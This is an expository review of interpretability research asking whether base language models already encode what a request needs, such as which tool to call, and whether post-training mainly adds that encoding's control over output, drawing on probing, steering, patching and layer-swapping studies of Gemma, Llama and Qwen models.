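# Recognizing what is asked versus acting on it in base and tuned language models

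## The question, and the measurements that can answer it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or a piece of one. Developers usually build one in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training is all the training after that, meant to make the model follow instructions, answer helpfully and refuse some requests. It produces a tuned model, which developers mostly release as the "instruct" or "chat" version.

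A base model and its tuned version can respond very differently to the same request. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) compares the tuned model InstructGPT with its base model, GPT-3. One prompt asks, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels through time to ancient Greece. InstructGPT wrote a story about a frog, while GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments. Another prompt asks about the purpose of a list in a few lines of code. GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT gave a slightly wrong explanation. The researchers picked these prompts to show the contrast, and they note that GPT-3 does answer the code question about half the time.

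GPT-3's continuation was not an error by the standard of its training, because writing assignments often come in lists. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the base model is "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage". The three new assignments were all in French and all asked for stories, and they involved the games of the gods, a distant age and time travel. The network had evidently encoded a good deal about the request. The output alone cannot show whether it also encoded what the user wanted done, in which case post-training only had to connect that encoding to the output.

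### What post-training changes on the surface

*Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) describes the usual tuning pipeline. In instruction tuning, every training example pairs an instruction with a target response. A chat template joins the two, using fixed tokens to mark where the user's and assistant's turns start. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but only the response tokens count towards its error. Preference tuning then raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one for the same prompt. Some developers also apply reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers.

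After tuning, the token that opens the assistant's turn is a strong cue for a successful response, because one always follows it in the tuning data. Pretraining text has no such marker. Chan and colleagues point out that even a good textbook may print "Answer:" and then a wrong answer, to explain the mistake. A base model that reproduces this pattern is doing what its training rewarded, so its low score on a task is weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

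The chat template also makes a fair comparison harder. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that chat-formatted prompts made Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small base model, produce gibberish. The comparison therefore had to use plain prompts for the base model and the template for the tuned one, which mixes the effect of training with the effect of format. The term "base" is also less precise than it used to be, because many developers now add a midtraining phase before post-training. According to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), midtraining data often include text in instruction format, so a recent base model may have read many requests together with their answers. If its hidden states encode requests, it may not have learned to do so from ordinary web text alone.

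### Competence, performance and the superficial alignment hypothesis

Linguists have long distinguished what speakers know of a language from what they say on a given occasion. In *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to language models and trace it to Saussure's *langue* and *parole* (1916) and Chomsky's competence and performance (1965). OpenAI had already suggested something similar in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), writing that tuning "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that prompts alone could hardly bring out.

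A year later, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. The hypothesis is that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment (roughly, post-training) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, a small set of examples should be enough to tune a model, and they tuned theirs on 1,000.

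*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) calls the hypothesis at best an over-simplification, because on mathematics and multi-step questions a handful of examples set the style of the answers while accuracy kept rising with more data. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found that a base model given only the superficial part of alignment still trailed the fully tuned model on school mathematics and truthfulness.

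Some of this dispute arises because "knowledge" and "format" are undefined. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) replaces both terms with a program length. Let C(T_δ | θ) be the length of the shortest program that reaches score δ on task T when the program can use a model's weights θ. The hypothesis is then that this length is small for many useful tasks that would need a long program without the model. This is much clearer, although no one has a principled threshold for how short the program must be. However, the length only measures how much someone has to add to the model, and doesn't show what the network already does when it receives a request.

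### Three things a hidden state might encode

At each token, every layer of the network computes a vector, often of several thousand numbers, called the hidden state (or residual stream). Each layer adds to the previous layer's vector, and the final layer's vector determines the next-token probabilities. An encoding is information about the request that researchers can recover from hidden states, whether or not the model uses it. Control is the causal effect of that encoding on what the model writes.

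Information about the request can mean several things. In one of the tasks Waldis and colleagues use, the instruction is to judge whether a text is linguistically acceptable, and the text is "The patient care for Adam." A researcher could look for an encoding of the task (judging grammar rather than, say, spotting stereotypes), of the input property the task depends on (here, that the verb does not agree with its subject), or of whether the request is harmful (this one is not).

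Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. Waldis and colleagues placed the instruction before the sample text, placed it after, or replaced it with worked examples. The information about acceptability in the hidden states over the sample text varied by at most 0.7 percentage points either way. When the sample comes first, the model encodes the bad grammar before it has read any instruction, so finding that encoding is not evidence that the model has registered what the user asked for.

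Testing whether a model recognizes harmful requests requires separate caution, because harmful prompts in research datasets tend to share vocabulary. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), a classifier trained on the hidden states of the tuned model Gemma-3-4b-it scored 99.6% on prompts from its own dataset but 29.5% on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, so it may well have learned the wording of the first dataset.

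### Three claims of rising strength

The presence claim holds that a simple readout can recover the relevant fact about a request from the base model's hidden states. The readout has to be simple for the claim to be informative. Vergara-Browne and colleagues cite a mathematical result that a transformer's hidden states, treated as exact real numbers, preserve everything in the input, so a complex enough readout could recover any fact the input determines. The claim fails if simple readouts of the base model do no better than chance, or no better than the same readouts applied to a crude description of the text, such as its word counts.

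The shared-layout claim is that the base model also holds this information along the same directions as the tuned model. The natural test is a frozen probe, a classifier trained on one model and applied unchanged to the other. If a probe trained on the base model works there but a frozen probe from the tuned model does not, post-training has rearranged the information and the claim is false.

The control-only claim is the strongest. It holds that the base model already encodes what is asked, in the same layout as the tuned model, and that post-training adds only the encoding's influence over the output. Anything that refutes presence or shared layout also refutes this claim. If it is true, supplying the missing influence from outside should make the base model act on requests about as well as the tuned one. The claim fails if tuned models encode things about requests that base models do not,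 or if no such intervention gets the base model to do what the tuned model can. It also fails if the base model's encoding already controls the output just as strongly, since post-training would then have had no influence to add. The results on mathematics from Raghavendra and colleagues are evidence against the idea that post-training in general adds only control, but they are weaker evidence about recognizing requests.

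### Reading a hidden state

A linear probe takes a hidden state h and computes p = σ(w·h + b), where σ converts the weighted sum into a probability. Training fits w and b to labelled prompts and leaves the model unchanged. The choice of token for h matters because the model has processed the whole request by the request's last token, but computes the first token of the answer slightly later, at the template's last token.

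Another method needs less computation. It subtracts the average hidden state of prompts without the property, B, from the average for prompts with it, A: d = mean(A) − mean(B). This difference in means is a direction in hidden-state space. The refusal direction, which makes a tuned model refuse, is usually computed this way. Cosine similarity, cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u||v|), compares two directions. It is 1 when they are the same, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. It also gives a readout that needs no training. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, average the hidden states of two or three example requests for each software tool a model can call, then assign a new request to the tool with the closest average.

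High probe accuracy means little without a comparison. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the standard comparisons, including training the same probe on randomized labels and subtracting its score, which exposes a probe that merely memorizes. Wu and colleagues used a comparison that is harder to pass. A separate sentence encoder, given only the request, identified the tool about as well as the model's own hidden state did.

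*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) applies a stricter test to questions about cause and effect. The readout must recover the right answer, flip when a minimal edit reverses that answer, and beat control readouts that stay at chance. The paper then computes Δ = Acc_probe − Acc_out, the probe's accuracy minus the model's. A large Δ suggests that information is lost between the hidden state and the output scores, but a bias toward one answer can also produce it, as a small counterexample in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) shows. In that example, a model always outputs class zero, while its score for class one reveals the true class exactly. A probe is right on every one of the model's errors, even though no information has been lost between the hidden state and the scores.

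### Changing a hidden state

Steering adds a direction d to a model's activations h during the run, h ← h + αd, where α sets the strength. When Wu and colleagues added the difference between two tools' average activations, eight tuned models called the target tool in 56–78% of held-out pairs. Random vectors of the same length had this effect in at most three of 210 pairs. At the last layer, a direction that only raised the score of the tool's name worked at least as well, so steering that late may just insert the name into the output. In the middle layers of the three models they examined closely, the tool direction worked better than the score-raising one, which is stronger evidence that it affects the choice of tool.

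Patching copies a hidden state from one run into another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example in which the researcher stores a hidden state while a model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", then inserts it while the model reads "The Colosseum is in". If the model then writes "Paris", that state matters for recalling the location. To patch along a single direction v of length 1, the researcher replaces h_B with h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v, where h_A is the stored state and h_B is the corresponding state in the second run. The stored state can also come from another version of the model, which makes patching useful for comparing base and tuned models.

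A larger effect is not necessarily better evidence. Some methods train the direction until patching it moves the output as far as possible, and on one benchmark such directions had a median effect two to three times that of copying the entire state. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that, to a first approximation, patching part of the state can have a larger effect than patching all of it only when the remaining parts move the output the opposite way. They recommend whole-state patching as the standard of comparison because it involves no training.

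### Decodable without effect

A property can be perfectly readable and still have no effect on what a model writes, as an invented example shows. Let h = (a, c). The number a is +1 when the user asks for a translation and −1 when they ask for a summary. The number c is +1 when the preceding text consists of translations and −1 when it consists of summaries. The model writes a translation if the score s = w·h is positive and a summary if it is negative.

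Suppose the base model has w = (0, 1), so that it continues whatever came before. If a page of summaries ends with a request for a translation, then h = (1, −1) and s = −1, and the model writes another summary. A probe that reads a still identifies the request correctly every time. If both kinds of page are equally common in the two groups of prompts, the difference in means is d = (2, 0), and steering along d has no effect because w·(h + αd) = −1 for every α. Suppose post-training then changes the weights to w = (2, 1) and leaves h alone. The same prompt now gives s = 2 − 1 = 1 and the model writes a translation, so the control-only claim is exactly true in this example.

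A careless experiment can go wrong even here. If translation requests in the sample tended to follow translations, d might come out as (2, 1). Steering the base model with α = 2 would then raise s from −1 to 1 and switch the output, but the whole increase would come through c, which is unrelated to the request.

Makelov and colleagues built a subtler version with three hidden units, h = (x, 0, x), and output y = 2h₂ + h₃, so the network returns its input x. The unit h₁ carries x but isn't connected to the output. The unit h₂ is connected but is zero on every input, so they call it dormant. Patching the direction that mixes h₁ and h₂ equally with its value from another input x′ makes the network return x′, just as patching h₃, the unit that actually carries x to the output, would. An intervention can therefore show that a direction is able to change the output without showing that it ever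 does so in normal use.

Trained networks can also encode information that does not help with their task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense could not help with that task, but a probe still recovered it from one encoder with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same encoder trained on mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors.

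In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) found a mismatch between what a probe could read and what affected a last-layer readout in Llama-3.3-70B Instruct, a large tuned model. At layer 8 of 80, a probe identified how expert the model's conversation partner was with 79% accuracy, where chance is 25%. Patching the difference in expertise into that layer produced only 1% of the full effect on the readout. Patching at layer 36 produced 86%, and by layer 40 the probe's accuracy had dropped to near chance. The evidence comes from one model and 28 synthetic conversations, but the mismatch is very large. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects, including states that changed the answer when patched although probes could read little from them. A failed probe therefore doesn't prove that information is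 absent, so even the claim that a model contains it is harder to refute than it looks.

The closest parallel to the control-only claim comes from outside language. *The Objective Decides* (2026) studies networks that learn to predict physical systems. Such a network can encode a conserved quantity almost perfectly without using it. Once the training objective rewards the conserved quantity, the direction that encodes it starts to drive the predictions. So training can make a network use an encoding it already had, at least in a physics model.

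## Reading what a request needs from a base model's hidden states

Researchers can test the same idea in language models with tool calling. The prompt lists a few tools, which are functions a program can run, such as one that looks up the weather and one that sends an email. The model answers a request by writing the name of the tool to use, followed by its arguments. Each benchmark request has one correct tool, so researchers can score both the model's output and a readout of its hidden states against the same label.

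Wu and colleagues made this comparison with their nearest-average readout on BFCL v3, a function-calling benchmark with about four candidate tools per request. They used the last layer's hidden state at the final prompt token, just before the model starts its answer. They excluded the request being tested from each tool's average, called its tool vector.

### Readable but not written

| Model | Writes the right tool name | Readout finds the right tool |
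|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B base | 2% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 4B base | 3% | 75% |
| Gemma 3 12B base | 5% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 10% | 82% |
| Gemma 3 4B tuned | 92% | 74% |
| Gemma 3 12B tuned | 95% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B tuned | 90% | 53% |

The readout works well on all four base models compared with guessing among the candidates, which would succeed about 29% of the time. The models themselves almost never write the right tool name. Their output scores may even be too high, because the scoring program can also count a tool name that appears in ordinary prose.

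In the tuned models the pattern reverses, and they write the right tool more often than the readout finds it. Gemma 3 4B went from writing the right tool on 3% of requests to 92%, while the readout barely changed, from 75% to 74%, as the control-only claim predicts. Llama's readout fell from 82% to 53%, but this is poor evidence that tuning removed anything, because the tuned model writes the right tool 90% of the time. The model can keep computing as it writes, so some of the missing information may not be in that one hidden state, but a simple average clearly misses a lot.

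The method makes the readout look better than it is, because when a tool has no other example request in the benchmark, the researchers use the hidden state of its description instead. A request tends to resemble other requests more than it resembles a description, so the task is easy when only the correct tool has examples. On 148 requests with enough examples to also train a linear classifier, the same readout scored 60% on Gemma 3 4B base and 70% on Llama 3.1 8B base, which still leaves a very large gap between readout and output.

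### How much of the gap is format?

A base model might encode the right tool but fail to write it only because it doesn't start an answer in the required format. Wu and colleagues tested this by adding the beginning of the answer to the prompt, up to where the tool name belongs. This did not help the Gemma models. The 4B base model wrote the right tool on 2.0% of 150 requests without the addition and 1.3% with it. Qwen 3 4B base did so on 58% without it and 80% with it, perhaps because its pretraining included instruction data. So not all base models have a gap between encoding the right tool and writing it.

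Llama was not part of that test, but results from another benchmark, MetaTool, suggest that most of its 72-point gap on BFCL is probably due to format. MetaTool offers ten similar tools per request, and its prompt always includes the start of the answer. Llama 3.1 8B base wrote the right tool name on 63% of these requests, and the readout identified it on 70%, though the two benchmarks differ in other ways too. Gemma 3 4B base still wrote the right name on only 6% of MetaTool requests, compared with 47% for the readout.

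Even the Gemma result depends on the prompt. On a simple list of 15 tools that the researchers wrote, again with the start of the answer already written, Gemma 3 4B base named the right tool for 10 of 15 requests, and the tuned version did so for 14. So the base model can turn a request into a tool name when the prompt is short and the tools are very different.

A further measurement on BFCL suggests what goes wrong there. The researchers applied the model's output weights to its hidden states and compared only the scores of the candidate names' first tokens. At the last layer, these are the scores the model uses to pick its next token. In Gemma 3 4B base, the highest-scoring candidate was the right one on 49% of 150 requests, compared with 53% for the tool vectors on the same hidden states. So the model's output scores rank the candidates almost as well as the readout does, but some token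 that begins none of the names usually scores higher. This closely resembles the earlier counterexample of a model that always outputs class zero, although the true class can be read from its score for class one. Much of the 72-point difference between Gemma's readout and its output may therefore be a bias against writing any tool name, rather than information lost on the way to the output.

At layer 28 of Qwen 3 4B base, the tool vectors found the right tool on 61% of requests, while the output weights found it on 28%, which is no better than chance. At the last layer, both methods scored 62%. So the middle layers carry information about the tool in a form that the output weights cannot read directly, and later layers convert it.

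### Topic or choice

The text-only comparison is the best reason to interpret these results cautiously. Wu and colleagues gave a sentence encoder, BGE-small, the requests without the list of tools. With the same nearest-average method, it found the right tool for 81% of requests, as often as the best base model's readout. A question about rain in Tokyo resembles other questions about weather, and this resemblance is enough to pick out the weather tool.

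High readout accuracy on BFCL therefore shows that a base model's hidden states contain the topic of the request. That supports a weak form of the presence claim, but a network could hardly predict text well without encoding topics. The accuracy doesn't show that the model encodes which of the listed tools it should use. Results on the harder MetaTool benchmark don't show this either, because the text encoder scored 75%, well above the 47% for Gemma 3 4B base and slightly above the 70% for Llama 3.1 8B base.

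To show whether a readout reflects the request's topic or the model's choice, a test needs cases where the same request leads to different answers. Wu and colleagues built such cases by running each MetaTool request twice, with the same ten tools in a different order, and the model sometimes changed its answer. Suppose it picks tool a in the first run and tool b in the second. A readout that follows the model's choice should give a, then b. A text-only readout has to give the same answer both times, because the request and the set of tools are the same. If that answer is a, it matches the model's choice only in the first run. Across many requests, a text-only readout therefore matches the answer from the same run exactly as often as the answer from the other run.

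The order of the list could produce a false positive, since a hidden state might reflect only which tools come early. The researchers therefore required in advance that the readout also match the model's choice on trials where the chosen tool comes later in the list than the alternative, and that at least 30 requests lean one way or the other.

Of the three tuned models, only Gemma 3 4B passed at the last layer. Its readout matched the answer from the same run 172 times and the answer from the other run 75 times. The counts were 76 and 76 for Qwen 3 4B, and 92 and 80 for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen failed because its readout at the end of the prompt is mostly noise. The similarities to the ten tool vectors are almost tied there, with a median gap between them of 0.0003, compared with 0.063 for Gemma. Repeating the identical run changed the readout's pick on 125 of 995 requests.

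The researchers then read the hidden states after the opening of the answer, just before the tool name. Qwen now passed at a middle layer, with 128 against 77. Llama still failed, though at the last layer it was only one request short of the 30-request minimum. The researchers chose this second position after seeing the first results, so these results are weaker evidence, but they fit the idea that a model may select a tool only when it is about to write the name.

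Deleting a tool gives a similar result. The researchers kept the request the same but removed the tool it needed from a list of 15. In 35 cases across the three tuned models, the model then named another listed tool. The last-layer readout predicted the replacement in 22 of these cases from the hidden state after the deletion, but in only 7 from the state before it. The hidden state therefore depends on the available tools as well as on the request.

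When the tuned 4B Gemma model chose a wrong tool on MetaTool, the readout from its hidden state matched that choice in 156 of 274 cases, compared with 73 for the text encoder. The hidden state must therefore contain something specific to the model's own answer, although this could be a misreading of the request rather than a decision about the tool.

All of these tests used tuned models. The gap between what can be read from the hidden states and what the model outputs is largest in base models, but the evidence that a hidden state encodes more than the topic comes from models that already output the right tool.

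### Exchanging tool vectors between base and tuned models

If post-training doesn't change how this information is laid out, tool vectors from a base model should also work on the tuned one. Wu and colleagues tested this in both directions, using the same plain prompt for both versions of each model. Chance was 20%. The results for Gemma 3 4B at two middle layers and the last layer were as follows.

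| Hidden states from | Tool vectors from | Layer 17 | Layer 22 | Layer 33 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 60% | 55% | 57% |
| Base | Tuned | 55% | 51% | 31% |
| Tuned | Tuned | 68% | 62% | 55% |
| Tuned | Base | 53% | 52% | 52% |

At the middle layers, reading each model with the other's vectors gave 78–93% of the accuracy reached with its own, which is direct evidence for the shared-layout claim. At the last layer, the base model's vectors still worked almost as well on the tuned model as its own did, but the tuned model's vectors gave only 54% of the accuracy that the base model reached with its own.

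The one-sided failure may occur because the base model's last-layer states differ so little from each other. In a separate measurement with 200 tools, the average cosine similarity between two tool vectors was 0.999 in Gemma 3 4B base and 0.960 in the tuned version. When all the vectors point in nearly the same direction, even a small general shift between the two models could outweigh the differences between tools. The researchers did not test this explanation.

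Results varied across other model sizes. For Llama 3.1 8B, exchanged vectors identified the right tool on 62–71% of requests at every depth tested, including the last layer. For Gemma 3 12B, the figure was only 22–38%, not much better than chance. The exchange also worked much less well when each version of Gemma 3 4B used its usual prompt format, with the chat template for the tuned model. When a probe fails to carry over between a base model and its chat version, the cause may therefore be the template rather than a change in how the model represents requests.

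The layout that the base and tuned models share in their middle layers may reflect the topics of requests, since a text encoder can do this task from the request alone. The two models could represent "weather" and "email" in the same way even if only the tuned model represents a choice between tools.

### Steering a base model towards a tool

Wu and colleagues also steered the base models from one tool to another, intervening at the last layer with the beginning of the answer already in place. They counted how often each model then wrote the target tool's full name.

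| Model | 5 tools: base | 5 tools: tuned | 15 tools: base | 15 tools: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 13 of 60 | 39 of 60 | 14 of 210 | 66 of 210 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 46 of 60 | 60 of 60 | 57 of 210 | 118 of 210 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 54 of 60 | 60 of 60 | 71 of 210 | 154 of 210 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 58 of 60 | 60 of 60 | 130 of 210 | 163 of 210 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45 of 60 | 58 of 60 | 91 of 210 | 126 of 210 |

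Chance is 12 of 60 with five tools and 14 of 210 with fifteen, so steering has almost no effect in the 1B base model. It clearly works from 4B up, and in the 27B base model it works almost as well as in the tuned one. The base models' tool directions therefore already have some influence on the output, and tuning strengthens it. With fifteen tools, tuning roughly doubles the number of switches at 4B but raises it by only a quarter at 27B.

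The base models' weaker performance on the task could explain part of this difference, but not all of it. Among pairs where the unsteered model had named the requested tool, steering switched 37 of 140 in Gemma 3 4B base and 113 of 196 in the tuned version. Stronger steering did not close the gap. In a separate run with 20 pairs, the base model's success rate peaked at 80% and fell to 65% at the highest strength, while the tuned model's rate reached 100% and stayed there.

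The steering direction itself partly explains the effect. Each tool name has an output direction, and moving a hidden state along it raises the score of the name's first token. The average cosine similarity between the steering directions and these output directions was 0.07 in the base Gemma 3 4B and 0.12 in the tuned one, and 0.12 and 0.18 in the base and tuned Llama models. When the researchers kept only the part of each steering direction that lies along the target's output direction and stretched it to the original length, it switched all 30 pairs in both base models.

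So a base model's last layer responds readily to steering in the right direction, and the model's own tool directions just have a smaller component in that direction. This is only a partial explanation, because steering at such a late layer may just insert the tool's name.

Steering success in the Qwen base models did not consistently rise or fall with size. Under a looser score that checks only the first five characters of the name, steering worked on 70% of 30 pairs in Qwen 3 4B base, 10% in the 8B base model, and 97% in the 14B base model. All three tuned versions scored at least 93%. This suggests that a result from one base model may not hold even for closely related ones.

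### One signal for instructions, or many?

Tool vectors are specific to each tool. Post-training would be simpler if models also had a general signal that an instruction is present and being followed, because strengthening that one signal could improve every task.

Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs “know” internally when they follow instructions?*, looked for such a signal in four tuned models. They paired each of five types of instruction, such as including certain keywords or ending with a given sentence, with the same 100 tasks, such as writing a résumé. A program checked whether each response complied. They then trained a linear probe to predict compliance from the model's hidden state after it had read the whole prompt but before it had written anything.

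The probe's AUC is the probability that it gives a higher score to a random prompt the model goes on to follow than to a random prompt the model doesn't follow, so chance is 0.5. On new tasks with familiar types of instruction, its AUC was 0.74–0.88, depending on the model. On a type of instruction it had not seen in training, its AUC was 0.50–0.56. The probe still failed to carry over to new types when trained on 25 types instead of five.

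A direction that predicts compliance for keyword instructions but not for instructions about sentence endings isn't a general instruction signal, and it may track the type of instruction rather than compliance. Success rates differ between types, and one of the models, Phi-3, followed every instruction about keyword frequency. A probe trained on several types together can therefore predict compliance better than chance just by detecting the type, which would also explain why it fails on new types.

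Heo and colleagues found that steering along the probe's direction raised the rate of compliance slightly, by 2 to 6 percentage points (for example, from 58% to 64% in Mistral-7B), whereas random directions lowered it in all four models. They tested steering on the same prompts they had used to train the probe, but a version with separate test prompts gave similar, slightly worse results. They also changed 20 prompts in different ways and compared the resulting shift in the hidden state with the probe's direction. In the two Llama models they checked, rephrasing a prompt moved the state along that direction more than making the instruction easier did, so the direction may reflect wordings that happen to work well.

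Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, tested the idea of a general signal more directly. They used three tuned models and nine tasks, ranging from an exact word count to a formal style. For each task, they trained a specialist probe to distinguish responses that satisfied the request from those that didn't. They also trained a general probe on all nine tasks.

Averaged over layers and positions, the general probe scored 68% on Gemma, 72% on Llama and 63% on Qwen, while the nine specialists averaged about 75%, 76% and 71%. This gap is too small to rule out a shared signal. Stronger evidence against one is that most specialists did poorly when tested on other tasks, with some exceptions among related tasks. Rocchetti and Ferrara also removed the directions that the general probe relied on, and most specialists lost very little accuracy, so the individual tasks did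 not depend on what the general probe had found. They measured the accuracy of other probes and not what the models wrote, so this result does not show whether the removed directions affect the models' output.

The two studies seem to contradict each other on timing. Heo and colleagues could predict compliance before the answer began, whereas Rocchetti and Ferrara found accuracy near 50% until the first words of the response. Rocchetti and Ferrara conclude that models monitor constraints while writing and do little planning beforehand, but their design can't support this because the models they probed did not write the responses during the experiment. The researchers inserted responses collected in advance after the prompt. For the failures, they used correct answers to a different version of the request, such as a 20-word sentence where the prompt asked for five words. A language model reads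 from left to right, so its hidden state before the response cannot depend on which response comes next. Since successes and failures were equal in number, a probe at that point could be expected to reach only about 50% accuracy.

After that point, their probes detect whether a given text matches a given request. Even this is doubtful for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, because for several tasks, open-ended text with no instruction activated the probes' directions more strongly than the actual tasks did. The probes had probably picked up general features of language. In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, text with no instruction caused little activation on most tasks. Neither study included base models. Running the same comparison on them could show whether these task-specific signals exist before post-training.

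## Where in the computation tuning changes things

Waldis and colleagues probed both base and tuned models. Each prompt asks for a yes-or-no judgment about a short sample text. A probe tries to predict the correct judgment from the hidden states over that sample (the input tokens) or from the hidden state at the "yes" or "no" that the model writes (the answer token). A difference between base and tuned models should appear at the input tokens if tuning changes how a model takes in the text, and at the answer token if tuning changes what the model does with the text afterwards.

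### Input tokens and answer tokens

The five tasks cover grammar, stereotypes, consistent reasoning, world knowledge, and tracking where the characters in a story have put things. Each task has 5,000 items. The main experiments used Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Changing the form of the prompt changed probe accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points at the input tokens and by up to 2.2 points at the answer token.

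The contrast is larger when the probes are compared with the models' own accuracy. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Across models, tasks and prompts, τ between the model's accuracy and the probe's was −0.15 at the input tokens and 0.62 at the answer token. Item by item within single tasks, the input tokens had some predictive value, with τ from 0.15 to 0.37, but the answer token was the better predictor in all five tasks, with τ from 0.22 to 0.70.

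Part of the 0.62 may come from where the probe was applied. Once the model has written "yes", the hidden state at that token starts out as the vector for the word "yes", so a probe there can read the answer the model has just given. The probe agreed with the model's answers most often in the early layers, where the hidden state is still closest to that vector, which is consistent with this explanation. This problem doesn't affect the result at the input tokens, because the model processes them before it writes anything.

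The representations at the input tokens also depend very little on what the user asks. One test replaced the instruction with an irrelevant one, asking whether the text contains the letter "a" a certain number of times. Probes for the original judgment lost about 2 points at the input tokens and 10 at the answer. So a model encodes whether a sentence is grammatical even when the user only wants its letters counted. Another test swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no". The models' accuracy fell by as much as 20.9 points, although the information at the input tokens and the answer barely changed.

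### Cutting off the instruction

In each layer, attention lets the hidden state at one token draw on earlier tokens. Waldis and colleagues blocked this path from the instruction to later parts of the text. When they blocked it only to the input tokens, the models' accuracy fell by 4 points. When they blocked it to everything after the instruction, accuracy fell by 58 points. In both cases, probe accuracy at the input tokens fell by only 0.8 points. The instruction therefore has most of its effect through the tokens that come after the input. Grammar was a partial exception, since blocking the path to the input tokens alone lowered accuracy on that task by 13 points.

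The 58-point drop exaggerates how much the models lost. Their average score fell from about 66% to about 8%, but guessing between "yes" and "no" would score about 50%. Most of their outputs must therefore have been something other than "yes" or "no", probably because the blocked instruction also contained the requirement to use those words. Waldis and colleagues accept this problem and treat the 58 points as an upper bound.

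At the input tokens, probes were about as accurate on base models as on tuned models in the lower layers, and slightly more accurate on tuned models in the upper layers. At the answer token, the tuned models' hidden states held substantially more information than the base models' did. Some of that increase could reflect tuned models answering correctly more often, since the probe may be detecting the answer. The more reliable finding is that tuned models answer better while encoding hardly any more information about the text.

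That fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, but only for judgments with a one-word answer. The probes also tested only for a property of the sample, not for the task the user set. The choice of token also matters for refusal, because harmfulness and refusal are easiest to read at different tokens.

### Swapping early states and late layers

A network can also be divided by depth. If a base model's early and middle layers already produce a finished encoding of the request, and tuning only connects that encoding to the output, then the tuned model's late layers should work about as well on the base model's hidden states as on the tuned model's own. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026, a different Zhou from *LIMA*'s first author) tested this directly.

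The test gives both models the same plain prompt, without a chat template. Each model writes its most probable token at every step, so the texts are identical until the first step where the tuned model and the base model prefer different tokens. Zhou then cuts both networks at about 60% of their depth, which is layer 19 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. The hidden states that reach the cut can come from either model, and so can the layers after it, which gives four combinations.

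Let Y(early, late) be the score of the tuned model's token minus the score of the base model's token, where B stands for base and T for tuned. These scores are logits, the numbers a model converts into probabilities. Replacing the base model's late layers with the tuned ones has two possible effects, depending on which states they receive:

Δ_B = Y(B, T) − Y(B, B)

Δ_T = Y(T, T) − Y(T, B)

The interaction is C = Δ_T − Δ_B. It is zero if the tuned late layers work equally well on both models' states, and positive if they work better on the tuned model's states.

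The earlier invented example shows what the control-only claim predicts. The hidden state is h = (1, −1) in both models, and tuning changes only the output weights, from (0, 1) to (2, 1). The new weights raise the score from −1 to 1 whichever model the state comes from, so both effects are 2 and C = 0.

Zhou measured C in five pairs of base and tuned models, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, on 600 prompts that covered conversation, formatting and safety. On average, the tuned late layers added 0.759 logits when given the base model's states and 2.439 when given the tuned model's states. The interaction is therefore 2.439 − 0.759 = 1.680, and the late layers' effect on the base model's states is only 0.759 / 2.439, or 31%, of their effect on the tuned model's states. The tuned late layers typically multiplied the odds of their preferred token over the base model's token by about 2.1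 with base states and 11.5 with tuned states.

Installing the tuned late layers on base states changed the top-ranked token in 48.6% of cases, but the tuned model's token ended up on top in only 22.3%. On tuned states, the top token changed in 52.9% of cases, and the tuned model's token ended up on top in 51.3%. So the tuned late layers change the top token about as often on either kind of state, but on base states more than half of the changes lead to a token other than the tuned model's.

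This interaction is evidence against the idea that tuning only connects a finished encoding to the output. It was positive in all five pairs, from 1.25 in Llama to 2.53 in Mistral, and stayed positive wherever Zhou made the cut, from 40% of the depth to just before the last layer. To check whether a general mismatch between the two models' hidden states could explain the pattern, Zhou fitted a rotation that aligned the base and tuned states as closely as possible. The interaction barely changed, from 1.609 to 1.615. It was about half as large at randomly chosen later disagreements as at the first one, so the first disagreement is not a typical token.

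But the interaction can be positive even if the base model already had the encoding. Suppose that in the invented example, tuning also doubles the first number in the hidden state, which records whether the user asked for a translation. The tuned state is then (2, −1). The base weights still give −1, but the tuned weights give 4 − 1 = 3, so Δ_T = 4, Δ_B = 2 and C = 2. Here the base model already encoded the request, and tuning both strengthened that encoding and connected it to the output. Zhou's results count against the strict control-only claim that tuning leaves the encoding alone, but they are compatible with a weaker claim that tuning amplifies an encoding the base model already has.

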